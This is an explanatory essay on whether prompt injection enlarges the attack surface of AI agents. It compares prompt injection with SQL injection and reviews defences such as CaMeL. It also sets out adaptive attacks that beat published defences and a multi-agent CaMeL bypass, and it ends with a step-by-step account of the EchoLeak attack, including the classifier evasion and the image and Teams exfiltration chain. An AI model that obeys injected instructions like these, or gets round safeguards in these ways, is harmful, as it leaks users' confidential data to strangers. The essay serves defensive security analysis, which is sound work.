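# Does prompt injection add to the attack surface of software, and what do autonomous AI agents change?

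## What an attack surface is, and how to tell whether it has grown

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model, a program that takes in text and produces the text likely to follow. The attacker puts words where the model will read them, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of, or as well as, its user's. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, placed prompt injection first in its list for language-model applications in both 2025 and 2026. The ranking doesn't show whether prompt injection adds to what attackers could already do. They had flawed code, stolen passwords and malicious software packages to work with, and some of the harm attributed to prompt injection might have happened without it. Security engineers use the term attack surface to describe what attackers can do.

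### Measuring an attack surface

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or take data out. The definition doesn't require a fault, so a web form that strangers can fill in is part of the attack surface even if the code behind it is perfect.

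A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, according to most of the definitions collected in NIST's *vulnerability* entry. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists both design decisions and code defects as causes on its *Vulnerability* page. So a system can be vulnerable even when all its code does what the programmers intended. An exploit is a way of using a flaw in code or configuration to make the system do something its owner did not allow. What an attacker gains from an exploit depends on privilege, meaning what the system lets a program or account do. An attacker who takes over a program running as root, the most privileged account on Linux, controls the whole machine.

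The idea of measuring an attack surface started with Windows. Michael Howard of Microsoft listed the features that attackers tended to use, gave each a weight and added up the weights. He, Pincus and Wing then used twenty such features to compare seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest measured surface, which was consistent with how the versions had fared against the worms of the time. But the weights came from the experts' intuition, and outsiders could not easily repeat the measurement. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) set out to replace that intuition with a definition.

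They sort what an attacker can use into methods, channels and data items. Methods are the parts of a program that receive or send data. Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach those methods, such as a network socket. Data items are stored data that both the system and an outsider can access, such as files, cookies and database records. Because data items count, an attacker can attack the system without connecting to it, by writing to a file that the system later reads. Methods deeper inside the program also count if the data reaches them. For example, when a web server passes login details to an authentication module, both the module and the code that received the details are part of the surface.

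These resources do not all weigh the same. Each gets a ratio of damage potential to effort. For a method, damage potential follows from the privilege it runs with; for a channel, from how freely its protocol lets data through; for a data item, from its type, since a file can hold executable code and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. Effort is the work of getting whatever access rights the resource demands. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, had already turned this into arithmetic, with a separate sum for each kind of resource:

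(Σ damage ÷ effort over methods, Σ damage ÷ effort over channels, Σ damage ÷ effort over data items)

A system's attack surface can now measure larger than another's in two ways. The system can have everything the other has and something more, provided that none of the shared resources counts for less in it. Or both can have exactly the same methods, channels and data items, but some resource in the first lets an attacker do more damage or takes less effort to use.

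Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant. The functions the assistant uses to send mail or open documents are new methods, so they add to the attack surface. Incoming email was already part of the surface, because the old mail program read it too, but it now carries more weight. The old program only displayed the words, whereas the assistant may act on them, so ordinary prose becomes less like a registry entry and more like a file containing code. An attacker needs almost no effort, since sending an email requires no access rights. If prompt injection enlarges attack surfaces, it probably does so mainly by increasing the danger of places where outsiders could already write.

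Some of the measure's limits matter here. Manadhata and Wing use it only to compare similar systems (the same mail service with and without the assistant would qualify), and they stress that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. A smaller one is not always safer either, since, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out, uninstalling security software shrinks the attack surface. They also measure an attacker's effort only by access rights, which does not account for attacks that work on some attempts and fail on others, as attacks on language models do.

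*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one AI agent, tries to make room. It scores each exposed interface by multiplying four quantities, then adds up the products:

A = Σ P × I × γ × λ

P is the measured probability that an attacker exploits the interface, I is the importance of what the attacker reaches, γ is the gain in privilege, and λ is how long the opening lasts. P is the doubtful term because testers measure it for an attacker of stated ability, and it would differ for an attacker with better ideas or more patience. The total therefore depends on the attacker as well as the system, whereas Manadhata and Wing left the attacker's skill and resources out of their calculation.

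### Agents, tools and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until a task ends. It acts through tools, which are functions that do things like send an email, run a command or open a page. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a task from its user. It may then fetch documents from a database, and it may write out its reasoning. Next, the model produces a tool call, which names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next round.

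All of this text sits together in the model's context. Wang and colleagues grade it by origin, treating the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, documents from the database as partly trusted, and tool call results as untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the environment they come from. More generally, untrusted content is anything in the model's input that someone other than its user or operator could have written.

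The model has no such grading built in. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the model's input as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), in which only special markers separate a user's request from the contents of an email. In one of the paper's tests, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The agent, running on the small open model Qwen3-4B, looks up the calendar entry, where the attacker has planted some text, and sends an email the user never asked for.

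In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in material the model reads while working. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the user is often the one harmed in the indirect form. The indirect form matters more for the attack surface because the attacker needs no access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that a web page, an email or a database record can carry the attacker's text, provided the agent comes across it.

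Long before AI agents existed, attackers used supply-chain compromise to reach victims indirectly, through software those victims already trusted and installed. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* entry, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes adversaries manipulating a product or its delivery before the final consumer receives it. NIST's *supply chain attack* entry extends the idea to any point in a system's life. In open-source software, the attacker often wants the build pipeline (the automated jobs that test, package and publish a project) or the publishing token (the secret that lets its holder release new versions of a package). An attacker with the token can send malicious code to everyone who installs the next release, without needing a language model.

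### Three questions to put to a case

Calling an incident a prompt injection does not settle whether the injection made any difference. That takes three further questions:

1. What could the attacker already write or reach?
2. Could an ordinary flaw or a malicious package have given the same result from that position, at similar cost?
3. What remains once the known fixes are in place?

Whether an injection adds to the attack surface depends first on where the attacker starts. An injection that works only from inside an administrator's account adds nothing, since whoever holds the account could do the damage directly. One that works from a public text box can add to the attack surface because outsiders can use it. The compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, started from the title of an issue, a note that outsiders can file on public software projects.

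A comparison with ordinary attacks has to assume the same starting access for the attacker. A software flaw that requires a login is not equivalent to an injection sent by email, which requires no access. The comparison also has to consider the effort involved. *Silent Egress* (2026) likens injections that make an agent leak data to server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gets a server to send requests of the outsider's choosing. It describes the injected version as more powerful because the attacker can use plain language and doesn't need to know the target's interfaces. Manadhata and Wing assume that software ships with vulnerabilities that someone will discover later, so the evidence can rarely show that no ordinary route existed. Usually it can show at most that nobody knew of one.

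If an attack fails once the operator has patched the software, removed the privileges the agent did not need, and required a person to approve risky actions, the injection was a way to exploit an ordinary mistake. If the agent can still do harm with the tools its job requires, the remaining exposure is new. There is reason to expect some, since NIST says that current mitigations do not fully protect against every technique and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model is exposed to untrusted content.

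### An old weakness or a new one

Many practitioners hold that prompt injection is a new way to exploit old weaknesses, which existing security practice covers. *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025) accepts that it can be a vulnerability but calls it "almost never the root cause" and argues that the bug to fix is whatever the injection lets the attacker do. *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) puts it in the same family as the buffer overflow, in which input spills over in memory and the processor runs it as code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) maps it onto known classes of software weakness. A post at tianpan.co (2026), the bluntest of these, argues that the agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them. The term goes back to a 1988 note by Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission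 to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. On this view, the solution has not changed since then, and developers should stop trying to recognise malicious sentences and make sure that text from strangers cannot control how the agent uses its privileges.

Others hold that prompt injection is a new class of weakness, because any text an agent reads can become an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that a model has no internal boundary between data and instructions that could be repaired. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls the problem architectural. Agents read web pages and emails as part of their normal work, and training a model to rank instructions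 by their source reduces the risk without removing it. Limiting an agent's privileges is also harder than it sounds. Android enforces permissions at a clear interface between an app and the service it requests, but an agent that operates a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds rules at that level hard to write and easy to break. Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, such as a configuration file. Wang and colleagues report that many defences do well on existing tests by suppressing such instructions, and that none of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

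Both camps can call the agent a confused deputy, and both would rather limit what it can do than filter what it reads. They disagree about whether an agent with such tight privileges is still worth having and, if it is not, how much of the risk returns when those privileges are restored. Definitions will not settle this, and the answer may well differ between an assistant that summarises mail and one that can release software.

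### The agent as target and as attacker

So far the agent has been the target, but agents can also carry out attacks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) treats the security of agents and their use in cybersecurity as two sides of one subject. The two roles are easy to confuse, especially when discussing repeated attempts, which work differently in each.

Repeating an attack against an agent can help because a model's output can vary from run to run, so a text that failed once may succeed later. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, twenty attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which the attack works within a stated number of attempts. Hofer and colleagues give both for GPT-5,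 a model from 2025, against injections that GPT-5 itself had written and refined. The rate was about 5% for single attempts and 30% when any one of four independent attempts was enough. (Four attempts at 5% each cannot exceed 20%, so the two figures probably rest on somewhat different bases, and their direction is safer to rely on than their size.) Repetition can also expose the attacker, and David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls because they can reveal an attack that is still being refined.

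When an agent attacks, its targets are often ordinary programs, and the same input to the same unpatched server will mostly give the same result. Trying again helps only if the new attempt uses something different, such as another address, password or known flaw. An agent can read the error from one failure, choose what to try next and keep going overnight. Manadhata and Wing define the attack surface by how a system is built, so a network has the same one whether one amateur or a thousand agents are probing it. Agents increase the share of that surface that attackers try, and a company can lose its data that way without having added an entry point.

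## SQL injection and prompt injection compared

People who see prompt injection as an old weakness often compare it with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text on a website and the database runs it as a command. Programmers know how to stop this attack completely, so the comparison would be reassuring if the same kind of remedy worked for language models.

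### A web form and a CV

Suppose a shop's website lets customers find their orders by typing a surname. The program builds a database query by joining a request for all orders under a certain name, an opening quotation mark, whatever the customer typed, and a closing quotation mark. If a customer types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, reads the rest of the name as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker can exploit this by typing an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, which the database runs. David C points out that one such field can let an outsider read or change everything in the database.

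A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The surname arrives afterwards, and the database only compares it with the surnames it has stored, so an apostrophe and any SQL after it are treated as ordinary text. The programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type, because no input can change a command the database has already parsed.

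David C compares this with a recruiter's system that gives a language model an instruction to score a CV against the job's requirements, followed by the candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the model to approve the application for interview. If the model does so, the candidate's data has worked as an instruction.

A developer could try to imitate the parameterised query by putting markers around the CV and telling the model to treat everything between them as data. This makes injection harder, but the model doesn't process instructions and data separately. It predicts the next token from all the text together, so the hidden line can still affect the result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security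 boundary. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) attributes the difference from SQL injection to the parser. SQL has a well-defined parser, so fixing the syntax is enough, whereas a model's response depends on meaning and partly on chance.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C concludes that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally good fix. He prefers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file, was also a confused deputy, but a programmer could repair it by making it check whether the user who named a file had permission to write to it. With a model, the programmer has much less to check, because the output carries no record of which words in the input led to it. When the recruiting model recommends an interview, the recommendation doesn't show whether the candidate's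 experience or the hidden line led to it.

David C advises designers to assume that, at worst, an attacker gets direct access to the model's tools. If the recruiting model can search the company's files and send email, the designer has to consider what a hostile applicant could do with both. He also cites a simpler principle from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An applicant can't send email in the company's name, so the model shouldn't be able to while it reads the applicant's CV. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

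The rule limits the damage an attack can do through tools, but it doesn't estimate how likely that damage is. It also doesn't cover the harm in the original example, where the recruiter believes a bad score. The next-token argument doesn't show that attacks will usually succeed, either. A system that only predicts tokens could still learn to ignore instructions inside CVs almost every time, and David C claims only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. His argument is a reason to doubt that a model can offer a guarantee like the parameterised query's, but experiments are needed to show how close a trained model can get to one.

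The history of SQL injection also leads him to fear a wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. By his account, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to bring about safer defaults, and the attack is now rare in websites. He gives no counts to support these dates. If he is right that prompt injection has no complete remedy, this history is too encouraging a guide, because safer defaults can only spread a remedy that someone has found.

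### What carries over from older flaws

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey from September 2026, takes the opposing view that prompt injection is a modern form of classical injection. It compares weaknesses by where the attacker's input enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary fails and what happens as a result. On that basis, it groups prompt injection with SQL injection, cross-site scripting, code injection and system command injection, all of which have entries in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses.

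Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, also see an old family of flaws. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents. Their comparison runs roughly as follows:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Input overruns its place in memory and changes what the processor does next | Bounds checks; memory that holds data and cannot run as code |
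| SQL injection | Input joins the text of a query before the database parses it | Parameterised queries |
| Cross-site scripting | Input becomes part of a web page, and a browser runs it as a script | Output encoding; rules on where scripts may come from |
| Prompt injection | Text from strangers shares one token sequence with instructions | None that is complete |

Most of the mapping holds. The attacker's text arrives through the same forms, pages and messages, the separation between data and instructions fails again, and the results can be similar, such as stolen data. The processing is different. As the survey notes, cross-site scripting exploits the syntax of code, while prompt injection works through meaning and context. That difference matters a great deal because the older remedies rely on a machine with fixed rules for what counts as code, which lets a programmer make sure that input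 is never treated as code.

MITRE's entry for prompt injection is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used in LLM Prompt Construction", which implies that the input can be neutralized. Database input can be, because a program can put a special character in front of each apostrophe so that it no longer ends the text. Nobody has found a way to rewrite a document such as a CV so that a model can use the information in it without the text being able to steer the model.

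The standard advice to limit database privileges still applies to prompt injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a visitor's request into SQL and run it. An attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model writes it from a plain-language request. A parameterised query would not help, since the attacker influences the command itself rather than a value inserted into it. But the chatbot in the paper has permission to use every table and run any kind of statement. A more restricted database account would limit the damage, just as it would for a badly written web form.

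The survey also covers defenses similar to those used against SQL injection. It describes StruQ, which separates instructions from data in the model's input, as a promising direction. It also lists spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can treat it differently. Other researchers had already broken both defenses.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. They criticised those tests for using a fixed collection of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods that nobody had adapted to the defence, when a real attacker can study the defence first.

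All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next batch. The researchers ran this loop with gradient calculations, with reinforcement learning, and with a search in which a language model suggested the changes. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The automated attacks produced these results:

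| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Wording the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model | StruQ | 100% |
| Training the model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detecting injections | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detecting injections | PIGuard | 71% |
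| Keeping a secret from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Succeeded in every case |
| Keeping a secret from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other defences target prompt injection. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The search found attacks that got past this defence by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Prompt Sandwiching and spotlighting.

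MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's task with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the material must have prompted them, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew this could write an injection that stayed inactive during summaries. On a selected set of scenarios, human contestants collectively succeeded in every one, compared with 69% for an automated search.

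These rates measure how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds, not how often a single attempt does. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power and guided their search with the detectors' confidence scores. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the figures aren't comparable across defences.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running, sees only whether an injection worked, and gets six rounds to improve it. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office and banking tasks while reading material that contains injections. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but the adapted ones succeeded in 28% of test cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks' success rate rose only from zero to 4.6%. PIGuard's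 failure rate therefore ranges from zero to 71% across the two papers, depending on the attacker and the model it protects, whereas a parameterised query stops SQL injection no matter how skilled the attacker is.

### Restricting what the model may do

In 2025 several researchers tried to build agents that would stay safe even if the model inside them followed an injected instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle and allow the agent different amounts of freedom.

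In the strictest design, the model picks actions from a fixed list and never sees the results, which suits a customer-service bot that only has to send people to the right page. A looser design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

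They suggest that the recruiting system give each CV to a separate model that has no tools and can only fill in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. A hidden instruction in a CV can still improve that candidate's entries, but it cannot lower anyone else's or start any other action. The injection therefore adds little, because a candidate could get much the same advantage by lying about their experience.

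CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the idea to more general agents. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside material. It writes a short program that carries out the task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. Whatever the tools return goes into variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
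3. When some text needs reading or summarising, the program passes it to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. Each value carries a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against the operator's rules, which might forbid sending private data to a stranger.

An injection can affect the quarantined model's answer, which can change which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new branch. The tags also provide a record that a model alone lacks, so the software can check on whose authority a value reached a tool.

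These restrictions make the agent less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Both figures come from o3, a strong OpenAI model of its time. Ma and colleagues later tested ten defences on five smaller, cheaper models and found CaMeL the most effective overall. But on four of the five, it caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack. Writing a correct program without seeing the data is hard, and weaker models are probably worse at it.

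Progent, another design, checks each tool call against a list of permissions. In the same tests, it lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT lowered the share for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 46%.

These designs also need to be tested against attackers who adapt, because the filters looked good until someone tried that. Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL, which several of them had helped to design. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a sample of AgentDojo tasks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 26% to 4%, and an attack written specifically to get past it did no better. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. Narisetty and colleagues concede that their specially written attack may have been weak, and their employer builds its products on this approach.

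In *AutoDojo*, adapted injections raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past that check. CaMeL tracks where data came from and does not judge its wording, so rephrasing an injection doesn't help the attacker if the operator has set the rules correctly.

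### Is this the counterpart of the parameterised query?

CaMeL does for an agent roughly what the parameterised query does for a database. It fixes the steps before any untrusted text arrives, so the text cannot add a step, however it is worded. CaMeL also fails in a familiar way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three CaMeL agents built around a database of job applicants. The user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

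One agent fetches the records, and the coordinating agent gets a summary from its quarantined model. Neither changes its plan. The coordinating agent then pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which handles messages. That agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, adds a step to its plan and emails the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinating agent made the same mistake as the shop's website by joining untrusted text to a command before the recipient read it.

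The researchers' fix gives each request a separate channel for data, much like the slot in a parameterised query. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the fix. The gap between agents therefore made little difference to the average success rate, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the agents without rules on where data could go. A list of approved recipients might have stopped the email, but a rule based on the data's origin might not have, because the third agent had no record that the text came from a database.

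The likeness is weaker when it comes to what goes into the slot. A surname in a parameterised query does nothing but wait for comparison. CaMeL may pass a variable's contents to the quarantined model, which an injection can still steer, and then put the answer into an email. Narisetty and colleagues list several further gaps:

- CaMeL does not try to prevent harm done by text alone, such as a misleading summary.
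- Its designers showed that information can leak through side effects, such as whether the program stops with an error.
- The tags are only as good as the first label, and a user who pastes in a stranger's text gives it the user's own authority.

The biggest difference is how much useful function each protection takes away. Customers don't need to write the shop's database commands, so a parameterised query takes no useful function away from the website. An agent's user, however, often wants outside text to decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests specify everything. Others leave out details, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file, and a few leave the action itself to the text, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded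 in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% in every group. For many of the open requests, they did so by limiting the agent to read-only tools. That restriction stops the agent from carrying out the attacker's additions to the to-do list, but also from doing most of the user's own tasks. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* makes a similar complaint about applying the design patterns to databases, because developers would have to predict every piece of data a future task might need.

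Users can approve individual actions instead, which CaMeL allows. But people who have to approve many actions get tired and stop checking, and an attacker can try to fool them too.

These designs come close to the protection of a parameterised query when someone can write down a task's steps in advance, but for open-ended work they protect the agent mostly by narrowing its task. For example, in the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer for a coding agent, the agent sees external code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most and no explanations or examples. A coding agent that reads documentation and bug reports in their original form does not have that protection.

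## EchoLeak: company data exposed by one email to an AI assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's own emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the security company Aim Security's research group, found that a stranger could steal some of that material by sending an employee one email. The group named the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds a timeline and an analysis of the failed defences, but takes its technical facts from Aim Labs, so it isn't independent evidence that the attack worked.

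### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Only employees can use a company's Copilot, so an outsider has to reach the model through something it reads. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, documents, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, can put an outsider's email and a confidential document in the same context.

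Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections before the model read them. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia points out that such a message is hard to recognise as an attack because office email is full of requests.

Copilot's search then had to retrieve the email. Systems of this kind often split a long text into chunks and represent each chunk as a point in a mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A short email occupies one point, so only questions near that point will retrieve it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each headed with a common office topic such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but it retrieved the email for questions on various topics,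 though Ravia doesn't say how often.

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email.

Once the email was in the model's context, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. This made the model a confused deputy. Ravia says the attack could take anything in the context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack more broadly, as an email that makes Copilot access internal files. Ravia's account, which comes from the finders, is narrower and suggests that what leaked depended a good deal on what the employee had asked.

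Writing the address down did not send it anywhere, and Copilot could not send email on its own. The researchers used the answer on the employee's screen as the way out, and got past the obstacles one at a time:

1. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. Its filter missed an alternative notation for links in Markdown, the simple formatting language it uses. The attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.
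2. The researchers replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images automatically, so no click was necessary.
3. The browser refused, because Copilot's page allowed images only from a list of approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own.
4. A Teams service on that list would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the server's log recorded the stolen data.

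The email also told its "recipient" not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of where the image came from.

The attack relied on language models to get in and to choose which data to take. A classifier misjudged the email, a search matched it by meaning, and the model followed its instructions. The data then got out through ordinary web behaviour. Incomplete filters and automatic image loading are old problems, and Reddy and Gujral class the Teams step as server-side request forgery. The attack needed both the injection and the relay, because the injection supplied the secret and the relay carried it beyond the screen of an employee who was entitled to see it.

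### Severity and repair

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft rated the attack as possible over a network, with no account and no action by the user (record reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2025). It also rated the damage as spreading beyond the faulty component, which raises the score. CVSS doesn't measure how much research it takes to find a flaw, so even a score of 9.3 is little help in estimating how much effort EchoLeak would have required from a criminal.

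According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft made partial repairs by April and deployed the full fix in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day the research became public. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to stop the attack before the fix.

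The advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is true in that it worked against a product companies were using, but nobody is known to have lost data to it.

### What a stranger's email could already do

The EchoLeak attacker starts with only the ability to send an email, so the attack has to be compared with others that begin with an email.

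The most common email attack is phishing, in which the email persuades someone to click a link and type a password into a fake page. A successful attacker may get the whole account, which is more than EchoLeak could take from one conversation. But phishing works only if the recipient makes a mistake. Companies can make that mistake less common by training employees, and limit the harm by requiring a second proof of identity.

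Attacks through webmail flaws require less action from the victim. In October 2023 the security company ESET reported, in *Winter Vivern exploits zero-day vulnerability in Roundcube Webmail servers*, that a hacking group had sent malicious emails to European governments and a think tank. The recipients used Roundcube, a webmail program that had a cross-site scripting flaw. When a recipient viewed the message, a script hidden in it ran in the browser, without the recipient having to click a link or enter a password. The script could list the mail folders and send their contents to the group's server.

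Some cyberattacks needed no user interaction even before EchoLeak, so an explainer published by the United Nations University is wrong to claim that traditional cyberattacks require it and that EchoLeak removed the requirement. In March 2023 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2023-23397, a flaw in its Outlook mail program that a Russia-based group had already exploited. As soon as Outlook processed a specially built message, even if the recipient never viewed it, the program contacted the attacker's server and sent it a value derived from the user's password. The attacker could use that value to sign in elsewhere as the user.

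However, flaws that need no click can be very expensive. In January 2022 Zerodium, a company that bought undisclosed flaws, offered up to $400,000 for one that would run an attacker's code in Outlook when an email arrived, without anyone reading it. Such a flaw would have given far more control than EchoLeak did, so the price isn't directly comparable, but it shows how much a buyer would pay for an attack that doesn't require the victim to do anything.

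So an email from a stranger could already send confidential messages to the stranger's server without the recipient clicking anything. EchoLeak allowed the same kind of theft, possibly with a wider reach, since Copilot draws on files and chats as well as mail, though a stolen password often opens those too. The attacker's way in, prompt injection, was new. Roundcube's developers could stop the same email from working by correcting the code that let its script through, but Microsoft had no equally complete fix for an injection. The attacker also didn't need to know what the company had, or sort through copied messages later as with the Roundcube script, because the email asked Copilot to find the most sensitive item.

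Prompt injection made only part of the attack easier. Writing the instructions took no knowledge of memory layouts or mail formats. Getting the data out still took skilled work, and Ravia describes the search through Microsoft's approved sites as "nitpicky" and "tedious". An earlier route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, so the researchers kept looking until they found Teams. An ordinary flaw could have given a similar result from the same starting point, but there is no evidence that anyone had obtained one for Copilot with similar effort.

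### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, where injected instructions make a chatbot hide private data in a web address. Ravia answers that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material, or could take only limited data. Both can be right, because the method of theft was familiar but Copilot's automatic search of the mailbox removed a step that had depended on the victim.

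Willison explains these attacks with what he calls the "lethal trifecta", a combination of three conditions:

- The system has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

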